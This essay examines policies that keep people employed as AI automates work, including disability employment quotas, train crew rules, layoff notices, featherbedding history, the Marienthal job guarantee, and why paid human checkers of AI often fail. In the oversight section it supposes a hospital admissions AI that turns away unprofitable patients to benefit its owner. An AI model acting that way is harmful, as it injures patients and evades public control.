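Austria requires firms to employ one disabled worker for every 25 others or pay a monthly tax. In the mid-2000s the tax was about €200, roughly 6% of the average wage. *Do Financial Incentives for Firms Promote Employment of Disabled Workers?* (Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller, 2009) compared firms that had just reached 25 non-disabled employees with firms just below. About one firm in 20 at the threshold employed an additional disabled worker because of the quota, which raised the number of disabled workers at these firms by 20%. The estimate fell to 12% in the version published in 2013.

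The 2009 figures imply that firms at the threshold averaged about 0.3 disabled employees, so at least seven in ten had none and owed the tax. Not every firm could have complied, because registered disabled people made up only 2% of employment, half of what the quota would have required if it had applied to every firm.

Lalive and colleagues found that only 8% of the extra workers had been without a job. About half already worked for the firm when they officially became disabled, and another 42% had been working for other firms. The quota may have helped some of the workers already at the firm to keep their jobs, but it led only about one threshold firm in 250 to hire someone who had been out of work.

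Austria spends the tax on firms that do employ disabled people, including those too small for the quota to cover. The money pays for adapted workplaces, training and wage subsidies, which came to about €65 million in 2005. This makes the quota's hidden subsidy explicit, but the fund shrinks as more firms comply.

A higher fine does not guarantee compliance. In 2010 Hungary raised its annual fine more than fivefold, to about €3,500 for each missing disabled worker. Firms with at least 20 employees had to fill 5% of their posts with disabled people, and a half-time employee on the minimum wage counted as a full place. *The Effects of a Disability Employment Quota* (Krekó and Telegdy, 2022) puts the fine at 170% of the wage cost of a half-time, minimum-wage employee. Even if that employee did no work, hiring them would have cost about 41% less than paying the fine, before recruitment costs.

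Firms filled only 26% of the places the quota required, and most employed no disabled workers and paid the fine. These fines raised 0.24% of GDP in 2011. Firms just above the threshold did respond, employing 0.24 to 0.29 more disabled workers each on average, or at least 0.16 after allowing for firms that had cut staff to escape the quota. When the government moved the threshold from 20 to 25 employees in 2012, the effect moved with it, which is good evidence that the quota caused the increase.

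Krekó and Telegdy attribute much of the low compliance to a shortage of candidates, because the quota had less effect in regions where fewer disabled people lived. The shortage should be smaller in an automated economy with millions of people looking for work, but creating workplaces for them would still cost money.

### A quota and a subsidy in the same model

Brazil requires firms with more than 100 employees to fill between 1% and 5% of their posts with disabled people. *Employment and Welfare Effects of the Quota for Disabled Workers in Brazil* (de Souza, 2023) compared firms that labour inspectors had visited with firms they would visit later. Over two years, inspected firms employed 20% more disabled workers, but their total workforce shrank by 3%. Szerman's study of Brazilian inspections found no fall in the employment of other workers.

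De Souza also used a model to compare the quota with a subsidy. The quota lowered overall welfare by 0.33%, while the best subsidy, set at 10.3%, raised it by 0.29%. The subsidy did better because disabled workers could move to the firms where they were most productive. A quota makes every large firm hire its share of disabled workers, even where the work suits them badly.

The size of this advantage is uncertain. De Souza's 2025 revision puts the welfare loss from the quota at 0.026%, less than a tenth of the earlier figure, and the subsidy no longer appears in its abstract.

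The reasoning should still apply to AI. Suppose a person costs $5 an hour more than AI in a nursing home and $25 an hour more in an insurance office. A subsidy of $5 an hour would keep people in the nursing home and let the insurer automate. A quota covering both would make the insurer spend five times as much as the nursing home to keep each person. Fines can reduce this waste, because a fine of $10 an hour would lead the nursing home to comply and the insurer to pay the fine and automate.

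### Rules that require a person in the role

Some rules specify the job as well as the number of people. Examples include laws requiring human review of AI decisions and union agreements that kept firemen on diesel locomotives.

US trains now generally need a crew of at least two. The Federal Railroad Administration first proposed a rule on crew size in 2016, after two accidents in 2013. In one, at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, an oil train that a lone engineer had parked for the night rolled into the town and killed 47 people. In 2019 the agency dropped the proposal, partly because it thought a staffing rule would hold back automation, and tried to stop states from setting their own crew rules. A federal court rejected that decision because the agency had not followed required procedure, according to FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size*.

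The agency adopted the present rule in 2024, under the Biden administration. In August 2026 an appeals court upheld it by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*. The engineers' union, BLET, credited the Trump administration with defending the rule. Railroads can still apply for special approval to use smaller crews, according to *Notice & Comment*, a blog on administrative law. A bill in Congress, the Train Crew Choice Act, would repeal the rule, *Progressive Railroading* reports.

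There is little direct evidence that a second crew member makes trains safer. The Federal Railroad Administration argued that, on locomotives without certain automatic safety equipment, two-person crews are less likely than one-person crews to have at least one type of accident, but it lacked the data to estimate the benefit in dollars. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the Lac-Mégantic disaster. The National Taxpayers Union, in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, objects that one-person crews already operate safely. But most American freight trains carry two people, so researchers have few one-person trains to compare them with, and the lack of data does not show that the second person is useless.

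Supporters of similar rules for driverless vehicles have had less success. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human operator in heavy autonomous trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In Texas, Aurora began hauling freight with nobody in the cab in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked it to. Aurora said the truck did not need an observer to operate safely, which suggests that a company can keep a person in the seat while giving them almost nothing to do.

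Robotaxis carry passengers without a driver in several American cities, including Phoenix and San Francisco. New York has been more restrictive, and in February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City.

Waymo's researchers have reported that its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. This is evidence against requiring a person to drive, but it does not establish whether an attendant who can stop the car would prevent some of the remaining crashes. An attendant can help only if they are paying attention. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety operator was looking at a phone.

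Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts won limits on automation by striking for three days in October 2024. The following February, members of their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, ratified a six-year contract that runs until September 2030 and bans fully automated equipment. Ports can introduce some semi-automated cranes, but press accounts of the deal say employers must add a worker for each new crane, even though one person can operate several remotely. West Coast dockworkers, by contrast, agreed in 1960 to accept new machinery in return for money.

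The crane clause protects jobs, and evidence about accidents would not settle whether it is a good idea. It ties employment to the machines, so the number of workers rises as employers install more cranes. A quota based on a firm's total staff would not have this effect.

### Layoff notices and dismissal rulings

American states have so far asked companies to report layoffs caused by AI rather than to avoid them. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes laws in three states. New York added a question about AI to its mass-layoff notices in 2025. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to say whether layoffs are connected to AI. From July 2027, California will require notice of mass layoffs caused by AI, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. A bill in Congress would require similar reports nationally.

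In the year after New York's change, no employer filing a notice blamed AI. Yet in the first 11 months of 2026, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts that employers attributed to AI, 21% of all the cuts it recorded. Some companies may blame AI publicly for layoffs but avoid doing so on an official form. Others may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

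Reliable reports would help a government direct subsidies to the jobs most at risk. But employers have a reason to blame AI for job losses if doing so brings a subsidy, and to blame something else if it brings a penalty.

Chinese rulings go further by making some dismissals unlawful. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, an arbitration panel sided with a map-data collector who was dismissed after the employer switched to AI. Chinese law allows dismissal after a major change in objective circumstances, but the panel held that adopting AI was the company's own business decision and did not qualify. In 2026 a court in Hangzhou ruled for a quality checker whose employer, citing AI, had offered him a job at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000 and dismissed him when he refused.

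These rulings do not ban automation or bind other courts, although officials publish such cases as guidance. A worker dismissed unlawfully can ask for the job back or claim two months' pay for each year of service, twice the normal severance. After five years, that is ten months' pay. If AI costs a sixth of the wage, the firm saves ten months' pay a year, so it recovers the compensation in one year.

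China's official trade union newspaper called for more labour protection in June 2026, arguing that regulators should not leave it to the market when automation is aimed only at cutting jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections*).

Layoff notices and limits on dismissal do not help people whom firms never hire. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that the employment gap among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI came mainly from reduced hiring. Strict dismissal rules could even widen such a gap, because they give a firm that expects AI to take over a job in two years more reason not to fill it now.

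### How quotas compare with payments

Quotas look cheaper than subsidies mainly because their cost does not appear in the budget. At a replacement cost of $5 an hour, keeping 10 million people employed costs $500 billion a year whether taxpayers or firms pay. A quota would still reduce corporate tax revenue, by $105 billion a year if the whole cost came out of profits taxed at 21%.

A quota avoids windfalls. In the earlier example of an industry where AI could do 30 of 100 jobs for $10 an hour less than people, the government paid $2 million a year to subsidise all 100. A rule requiring the industry to keep 100 people would cost firms $600,000 a year, because they would lose money only on the 30 jobs they wanted to automate. The other $1.4 million of the subsidy is a transfer from taxpayers to firms and workers, so ending it saves society nothing, but the government no longer has to raise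 the money.

Firms can evade both policies. They can claim subsidies for workers who exist only on paper. Under a quota, they can hire people in name only or cut staff to stay below the size at which it applies. In Brazil, inspections raised hiring of disabled people by about 7%, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Do Enforcement Spillovers Boost the Effectiveness of Disability Employment Quotas?* (2024), and the effect that spread through firms' networks could be up to twice as large as that of direct fines. But inspectors would find it harder to judge whether an employee's work is real than to check that the employee exists.

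New companies that never hire many people are a more serious problem for quotas. The quotas in Saudi Arabia, Austria, Hungary and Brazil all exempt small firms, so a company with nine employees and a million AI agents would be exempt from all four. Larger companies could also comply easily, because these quotas measure protected workers as a share of staff. AI agents don't count as staff, so a company with 50 employees already has an entirely human staff, however many agents it uses.

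A government could base the quota on revenue instead, but this would hit some businesses much harder than others. Suppose each company had to employ one person, at $60,000 a year, for every $500,000 of annual revenue. A fully automated company with revenue of $100 million would have to hire 200 people, at a total of $12 million a year. An AI developer with a profit of $60 million could afford that, but a wholesaler with a profit of $2 million could not. Basing the quota on computing power would avoid this problem, though regulators would have to measure how much each company uses, including what it rents abroad.

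A wage subsidy does not force a company without employees to hire anyone either, but it makes hiring cheaper from the first employee. A payment for retaining existing staff gives such a company nothing. Evidence from Nitaqat suggests that a quota can influence new firms if it covers them from the start. Firms that entered after the first month had a Saudi share of employees 4.7 percentage points higher than similar firms that entered in that month. Peck could not tell whether the quotas also discouraged people from founding firms.

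The policies differ most in how much control they give workers. An ordinary subsidy or quota lets the employer decide what the worker does. A crew rule puts the worker in a particular post, such as that of a train conductor, who can apply the emergency brake. The conductor then has some control over the train, but none over what the railroad charges or where it invests.

A crew rule can also restore bargaining power that a subsidy cannot. In the earlier strike example, the employer and the state together gained 35 a day when a subsidised worker went on strike, because AI could take over. If the law requires a qualified person for the work to go ahead, AI is no longer a substitute. The state pays no subsidy, so it saves nothing during a strike. If all the qualified workers strike, the employer loses 80 a day in output and saves 50 in wages, a net loss of 30, the same as before AI arrived.

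A quota on total headcount would probably not let workers halt production by striking. Strikers normally remain employees, so the firm would still meet its quota while AI did their work. The rule has to stop the machine from running when the person is absent, as the crew rule generally does for trains.

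## What becomes of jobs that exist only because someone pays for them?

A subsidy or a rule on crew size can keep someone in a job without giving them anything useful to do. Make-work is paid activity whose output nobody would miss. To test for it, suppose the worker stays home for three months on full pay and nobody takes over the work. If nobody else is worse off, then or later, the job is make-work.

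A job may still be useful even if its customers don't cover its cost. Suppose a carer's visit to a man with dementia costs $30, and he can afford only $10. The visit is worth another $40 in total to his daughter, who can go to work, and to the hospital, which has fewer falls to treat. No business will offer the visit for $10, although it is worth more than it costs. The market underpays for the visit because the daughter and the hospital benefit without paying, and a $20 subsidy would make up the difference.

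Because of AI, we have to ask whether the output would continue without the worker. If a subsidised clerk stays at home and software processes the same files, nobody is worse off. The clerk is not needed, even though the work is useful.

This affects how much influence the job gives its holder. Make-work produces nothing of value, so V in the strike formula is zero, and a strike costs the employer nothing and saves it whatever part of the wage it was paying. If the clerk strikes, the employer loses no more than the price of the software. The carer has more leverage if no machine can take over, because a strike would hurt the family, who can complain to the government. Unless the law requires a person in the post, a subsidised worker has bargaining power only if somebody would miss the output and the output would stop without the worker.

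### Firemen on diesel locomotives

The fireman on a steam locomotive tended the coal fire. Diesel locomotives have no fire, and the first ones in the United States ran with only an engineer in the cab. Horowitz, in *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*, describes how the firemen's union threatened a strike in 1935 and won a place on one railroad's diesel passenger trains. A national agreement in 1937 then required a fireman on most diesels. The requirement looked cheap, at about 700 extra jobs and $445,000 a year, but diesels went on to replace steam almost everywhere.

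Time's *Railroads* reported that by 1962 a presidential commission was recommending that the railroads gradually eliminate more than 40,000 firemen's jobs on freight and yard engines. The railroads claimed that featherbedding, their term for work rules that made them pay for labour they didn't need, cost them a total of $500 million a year.

The firemen did useful work. Emergency Board No. 154 (1963), a panel that President Kennedy set up to prevent a national strike, noted that the railroads accepted the need for most of what firemen did on freight diesels. They watched the left side of the track, passed signals to the engineer and dealt with engine faults. The railroads argued that the rest of the crew could do all this. On freight trains a brakeman usually rode in the cab with the engineer, so a third person added little.

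Congress then imposed binding arbitration, for the first time in peacetime. In November 1963 the arbitrators found no evidence that firemen did nothing useful, but ruled that most freight and yard trains could run without them. Time magazine put the number of firemen on those trains at 33,000. The union could keep firemen on 10% of crews, chosen for safety or workload.

The award eliminated 18,000 firemen's jobs, according to Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), and saved the railroads more than $1 billion in six years. The railroads estimated that restoring the jobs would have cost $233 million a year, or about $12,900 per job. Restoring them would have raised the total cost of firemen to about two-thirds of the industry's net operating income in 1969.

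The award was binding for only two years, and the dispute continued after it expired. In 1970 the union presented statistics linking a rise in accidents to the loss of firemen. The railroads disputed the link, and the board was not persuaded. About 5,000 of the jobs remained in 1985, when another presidential panel recommended eliminating them as their holders left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. The union and the railroads agreed to this that autumn, 48 years after the national agreement.

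The firemen had little power of their own. When Canadian Pacific's firemen went on strike in May 1958, the other railway unions gave them too little support, the trains ran without them, and they gave up after three days. In the United States, the 1963 dispute involved five unions whose members could have stopped trains on 92% of the country's track. The firemen's jobs lasted as long as they did largely because other railway workers were hard to replace.

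The fireman's job did serve as training for engineers, who were promoted from the ranks of firemen, and a three-month absence would not reveal that function. The union argued in 1970 that eliminating firemen had caused a shortage of engineers. According to the United Transportation Union's summary for its members, a later agreement required each railroad to train firemen for promotion. A job that adds little today can be worth keeping as an apprenticeship, but only if there will still be a job that needs the skill.

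### Type that nobody printed

Newspaper typesetting is a clearer case of make-work. From the 1890s, advertisers could send newspapers a cardboard mould of a finished advertisement. The newspaper cast a printing plate from the mould, so its own printers had no type to set. Their union, the International Typographical Union, persuaded publishers to have the printers set the same advertisement anyway, when they had time, at normal pay. Printers called this "setting bogus". They usually melted the type down without printing anything.

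Publishers challenged the practice under a 1947 law that barred unions from making employers pay for services nobody performs. In *American Newspaper Publishers Association v. NLRB* (1953), the Supreme Court called the practice wasteful but ruled 6–3 that it was legal, because the printers really did set the type. An inspector enforcing an employment quota could face the same difficulty.

Printers set bogus for about eighty years, until computers replaced metal type. In a 1974 contract, the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* guaranteed about 1,800 printers a job until retirement in exchange for the freedom to automate typesetting. The *Times* printed its last edition from metal type in 1978. The printers' union merged into the Communications Workers of America in January 1987.

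The printers could insist on setting bogus, which was useless work, because publishers also needed them to set the day's news. Their strike in 1962–63 shut down most of New York's big newspapers for 114 days. By 1974 computers could do much of the typesetting that publishers needed, and the printers gave up their say over the machines in return for job security. That was probably a good bargain for each printer, but it left the trade with no power over what publishers did next.

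Firemen and printers used power they already had, or could borrow from other workers, to protect jobs. A subsidy meant to preserve human control would instead have to pay for jobs in the hope that they gave people power.

Workers can also have income security without make-work. When an arbitrator let the Chicago and North Western railroad cut telegraphers' jobs in 1962, the railroad agreed to pay dismissed telegraphers 60% of their annual earnings for up to five years, according to Time's *Public Policy*.

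### Factories that expected a rescue

Unneeded jobs were common in the state-owned industries of the Soviet Union and eastern Europe. The Hungarian economist János Kornai explained this in *Economics of Shortage* (1980) with the idea of a soft budget constraint. Managers of a firm with a soft budget constraint expect the state to cover its losses through grants, tax relief, easy loans or higher prices, whereas a firm with a hard one has to cut costs or close if it keeps losing money.

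Suppose a factory earns 100, spends 20 on materials and pays 100 workers 1 each, although it needs only 80 of them. It loses 20. If the state covers the loss, the manager has no financial reason to dismiss anyone. The manager also has reasons to keep spare workers, because materials often arrive late and production must be rushed at the end of the month, and because the planners may raise the factory's target. In centrally planned economies, managers therefore wanted more workers, which created a national shortage of labour even though many people had little to do at work, a condition Kornai called "unemployment on the job".

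An experiment at a chemical works in Shchekino gave some idea of how overstaffed Soviet industry was. From 1967 the works could keep its wage budget when it cut staff, and share some of the savings among the workers who stayed. It shed nearly 900 workers in two years while output rose by about 80%. New equipment accounted for some of the increase, but the works had clearly employed more people than it needed. Planners later raised the targets and cut the wage budgets of firms that tried the same method, which removed their reason to save labour.

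We know less about how overstaffing affected effort. Workers had little fear of dismissal, but they also had to wait for missing parts and found little in the shops to spend a bonus on, so it is hard to say how much of the slack came from job security alone.

The evidence on skill is more encouraging. Fuchs-Schündeln and Izem (2012) compared areas on either side of the former East-West German border. They attributed the East's low productivity after reunification mainly to the jobs available there, and found that workers' skills transferred fairly well. Decades in overstaffed firms had apparently not ruined people's general abilities. East German workers had made real products, though, so the finding may not apply to people paid to do nothing useful.

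A wage subsidy can create a soft budget constraint if the government adjusts the payment to each firm. A firm that receives a fixed payment per worker can still go bankrupt. However, the smallest subsidy that saves a job depends on what AI would cost that particular employer, so a government trying not to overpay would have to negotiate. If it raised the payment whenever a firm threatened to automate, managers would learn to expect a rescue and have little reason to find useful work for the people they kept.

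Workers in overstaffed firms sometimes had power. In August 1980, strikes at Polish shipyards and other state-owned firms forced the government to recognise Solidarity, an independent trade union. Many of these firms had more workers than they needed, but none could run without workers, and the state needed their ships and coal. A fully automated company could keep running even if all its subsidised workers went on strike.

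### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied unemployment in the Austrian village of Marienthal after its factory closed during the Great Depression. They found that people without work lost their sense of time and purpose as well as their income. Ninety years later, the regional employment service tested a job guarantee there. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) reports the results.

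From October 2020 to March 2024, anyone in the municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months could have a job after about eight weeks of training. The employment service first looked for a private employer, and paid all of the labour costs for three months and two-thirds for the next nine. People who did not find a place this way worked for a new social enterprise, doing carpentry, sewing, gardening and renovation, among other work. Participants could refuse a job without losing their benefits, but nobody offered one after the training refused.

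Kasy and Lehner matched the first 62 participants in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months before the other. In February 2021 they compared the 31 people in the early group with the 31 still waiting for their jobs. The last five rows of the table are scores from 0 to 1, based on surveys that about 20 people in each group answered.

| Outcome | Early group | Still waiting |
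|---|---|---|
| Share of days in work since October 2020 | 53% | 6% |
| Monthly income | €1,280 | €888 |
| Economic security | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Wellbeing | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Sense of collective purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Physical health | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The differences in collective purpose and physical health could easily be due to chance. A comparison with long-term unemployed people in similar towns suggests that the main benefits lasted into the following year, although only about a third of those people answered the surveys.

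Long-term unemployment almost disappeared from the municipality. Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the programme took jobs from other residents or led recently unemployed people to search less hard for work. The evidence that total unemployment fell is weaker, because the estimated drop of about one percentage point was not unusual compared with chance differences between towns.

Over three and a half years, participants worked an average of 555 more days than similar people elsewhere. Subsidised jobs accounted for 518 of those days, and only 38 came from ordinary employment or self-employment. The programme raised employment mainly by continuing to pay for jobs, which was its purpose.

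Up to the end of 2022, the trial cost the public €388 a month more per participant than the usual benefits and services, and raised each participant's income by €390. A cash grant could also raise incomes by about as much as it cost, so the argument for providing a job depends on its other benefits. The trial could not show how much of those benefits came from the job rather than the extra money, because nobody received the same income without a job. Kasy and Lehner think €390 a month is unlikely to explain the large improvements. They cite a review that found only small gains in wellbeing from cash payments in poorer countries, and a US study that found no evidence of gains.

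*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh in which some people received paid work and others a similar amount of cash. Work improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. The result supports Kasy and Lehner's interpretation, although refugees with few other ways to fill their days may value work more than most people would.

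In slides from an earlier presentation of the Marienthal project, Kasy and Lehner (2023) suggested that such programmes might strengthen the bargaining position of the worst-off, because people with a guaranteed alternative can refuse bad jobs. The trial did not measure influence, such as whether participants negotiated better terms, had more say at work or became more active in politics.

It also didn't put a value on everything they produced. Some of the work was clearly useful. Two participants helped at a centre that offers animal therapy to disabled children, which allowed the centre to take more children, and others grew vegetables that anyone could pick for free. Social workers helped match the jobs to people's health and interests. A national programme for millions might struggle to give each person that much attention and would probably end up with more make-work.

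### Whether the work has to be useful

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on people who do not work or do not need to, to learn how people might fare if AI replaced much of human labour. It uses Jahoda's theory that work provides daily structure, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose as well as income. Losing a job against one's will is very harmful. In a Danish study of plant closures, people who lost their jobs were 79% more likely to die that year than they would otherwise have been, and still 11% more likely twenty years later.

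People who chose to retire, however, are mostly satisfied with their lives. Unemployed people in Germany also became happier when they reached retirement age, although their income and daily routine barely changed. They had no more useful work than before, but they no longer had to think of themselves as people who ought to have a job. So part of what a job provides is respectability, which society could grant in other ways.

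People whose jobs involve little work can also report high wellbeing. Governments in most Gulf states employed more than 60% of working citizens in 2001, and public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private employees. Researchers attribute this to job security, higher pay and lighter workloads. Because the pay is higher, it is hard to tell how much the jobs themselves contribute to happiness, and work with a light workload may still be useful.

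People seem to suffer when they see that their work is pointless. Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) paid students to build Lego figures, offering less for each successive figure. At the same rates of pay, students whose finished figures stayed on the desk built 10.6 on average, while those who watched the experimenter take theirs apart built 7.2. This was a short laboratory task, but it closely resembles setting type that will only be melted down.

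Research on real jobs suggests the same thing. Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022) found that the 4.8% of European employees who did not think their work was useful had worse psychological wellbeing. Unhappy people may also judge their jobs more harshly, so we can't tell from a survey which caused which. Chan and colleagues report that older volunteers benefit more when they feel appreciated. A separate interview study in Marienthal concluded that the benefits depended on giving participants purposeful work that suited their circumstances.

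On this evidence, wellbeing depends more on whether workers and their neighbours believe the work is useful than on whether anyone would miss it if it stopped. A programme could therefore raise wellbeing with jobs that only seem useful, at least until people realised that they weren't.

Chan and colleagues conclude that money alone, such as a basic income, would be "highly insufficient". Their review excluded studies of basic income, so this conclusion rests on evidence about other groups. The review also suggests that people may need less than a full-time job, since some studies find that older people benefit from as little as one hour of volunteering a week.

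### Benefits to workers and control over the economy

Workers an automated economy doesn't otherwise need could take over if the machines fail. A hospital might pay nurses to stay able to assess patients without AI, much as a town pays firefighters who spend most of their shifts waiting. Patients would need these nurses during a breakdown, so the jobs would not be make-work. Keeping them could also give people some control, because a hospital that can run without its AI system is freer to switch it off. But the nurses would need regular practice, since people who mostly supervise AI can lose the skills needed to replace it.

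Paid jobs can improve morale without giving people control. Chan and colleagues warn that state jobs in the Gulf have made citizens dependent on the state. After the oil price fell in the 2010s, governments there cut subsidies on necessities and often responded to public objections with more repression. Citizens had been paid and fairly content, but that gave them little power to resist.

Contentment might even make control harder to keep, because people who are satisfied with their subsidised work have less reason to ask who controls the machines. Ross describes a similar effect of patronage in oil states.

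## Can paid overseers catch what machines get wrong?

Checking the work of machines seems like the ideal job to subsidise, because a checker who finds important mistakes does useful work and may also have the authority to stop the machine.

Owners want to catch machine mistakes that cost them money. But a machine can also harm people in ways that benefit its owner, as when a hospital's admissions system turns away patients whose treatment loses money. Overseers who catch only what the owner wants caught may be useful employees, but they give the public no control over the owner.

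### What careful checking costs

Suppose a checker earns $30 an hour and needs four minutes to check an item properly, so each check takes $2 worth of effort. The checker could also approve the item unread without the employer knowing. If the employer pays a bonus for each error caught, checking is worth the effort only if the bonus is at least $2 divided by the error rate. The table shows the results for 1,000 items, assuming a careful checker catches every error.

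| AI error rate | Errors in 1,000 items | Smallest bonus per caught error | Total if the employer pays per caught error | Total if the employer pays per correct item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | $20 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 1% | 10 | $200 | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2 million |

An employer that can confirm every catch pays the checker $2,000 in total however good the AI is, but at an error rate of 0.1% that pays for one catch instead of 100. Often the employer can tell only whether the finished item is right, not whether the AI or the checker got it right. It then has to pay $2,000 for every correct item, including those the checker never looked at, and the total rises to $2 million.

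Bastani and Cachon (2025) named this problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*. It arises when the employer cannot observe effort, pays for results, and uses an AI that fails rarely and unpredictably. According to Knowledge at Wharton's account of their work, a firm may respond by limiting its use of advanced AI, by trusting the AI completely and accepting some failures, or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. The firm may choose one of these options even when a good AI and an attentive person would together produce the best result.

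Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model the AI is wrong with probability p. A checker who makes effort e catches an error with probability q(e), at a personal cost of c(e). If the employer pays R for each correct item, the checker increases effort until

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e),

where q′ is how much a little more effort adds to the chance of a catch and c′ is what that effort costs. If p falls to a hundredth of its old value, R has to rise a hundredfold to keep effort the same. Yin and colleagues treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of this one. They also show that, for a checker with a fixed number of tasks, no payment rule based only on accuracy stops the cost from growing without limit as errors vanish. The minimum they derive for the cleverest rules grows much more slowly, though. If money is worth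 the same to the checker at any income, it triples between an error rate of 10% and one of 0.1%.

Both results depend on pay never falling below zero. An employer that could fine a checker $2,000 for each missed error would need no bonus, but few workers could afford the fine. Dismissal is a more realistic punishment. At an error rate of 0.1%, someone whose job is worth much more to them than $2,000 has good reason to check carefully, as long as the employer finds out about missed errors. At one error in 100,000, the job would have to be worth $200,000 more than the worker's next best option. A job guarantee weakens this threat because a dismissed checker can take another guaranteed job.

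Checking is also much cheaper when people know where the AI tends to fail. Suppose the one error in 1,000 items always falls among ten that a checker can recognise as risky. Checking those ten takes 40 minutes and costs $20, while checking all 1,000 takes about 67 hours. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls judging when to trust the AI a "third skill", alongside reviewing and repairing its output. This skill would make oversight better, but few people would be needed to do it.

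### How people respond to a machine that is usually right

Better pay cannot entirely solve the problem, because people overlook rare things even when searching for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task loosely based on screening baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did.

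A machine that confidently gives bad advice can also mislead its overseers. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9% for the doctors who saw the original advice. The sample was small, but the training clearly did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice.

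Experience seems to help overseers somewhat. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, accuracy was about 80% in every group. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time and very experienced ones 46% of the time.

Some older evidence supports the idea that a worse machine makes people more attentive. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gave recruiters AI of differing quality to help them assess job applications. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time on each application and were less likely to pick the AI's candidate automatically. The experiment involved 181 recruiters and 44 applications, according to Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*. More recently, Anthis, Cha and colleagues, in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User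 Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people an AI that drew diagrams and got 10%, 30% or 50% of them wrong. People sensibly used it less after seeing more errors, but this means that users have little reason to be suspicious of a machine with few visible faults.

People sometimes trust machines too little. Moehring and collaborators studied several hundred radiologists, in work described by Wharton, and found that access to an AI tool did not change their average performance, although the tool alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. The radiologists gave the AI's assessment too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two assessments as independent when both came largely from the same image. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) describes an online fact-checking experiment that found both too little trust and too much.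 People relied too little on the AI's predictions, partly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, but they also made less effort when the AI was confident.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Adding AI helped when the person was better alone, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better alone. Most of these experiments gave people little training and no special knowledge of the case, so they probably understate what a good overseer could add. Still, a subsidy meant to preserve jobs as AI overtakes people would mostly pay for oversight where the person is worse than the AI.

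Bonuses can make people more careful. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people without a suitable incentive tend to accept the AI's advice even when their own judgement would have been better. The combined results of people and AI improved when bonuses targeted the cases where human judgement was likely to add the most. But participants found the work more demanding and completed fewer tasks, and some stopped relying on the AI even when it was plainly better than they were.

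The benefits of checking may also be concentrated among a few good checkers. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. Checking takes effort, and its benefit depends on how often the AI fails and how good the worker is at noticing. Workers below a certain level of ability rationally do not check at all, so two people who differ only slightly in ability can behave very differently. That threshold rises as the AI improves. With the paper's example functions, if the AI's failure rate falls from 35% to 1%, a worker has to be 35 times better at spotting errors, by the paper's measure, before checking becomes worthwhile. This result is theoretical, but it counts against a programme to turn millions of displaced workers into overseers.

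Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, add that people who overestimate an AI can cut their own effort so much that a better AI produces worse results overall. In their model, people who underestimate the AI still get better results as it improves, but more slowly. An employer that exaggerates its AI's abilities to staff may therefore do more damage than one that understates them.

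### Losing the skill to check

Overseers also need to know the work well enough to notice the machine's mistakes, and they may lose that knowledge if the machine does most of the work. Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators get less practice at taking over as the system becomes able to do more.

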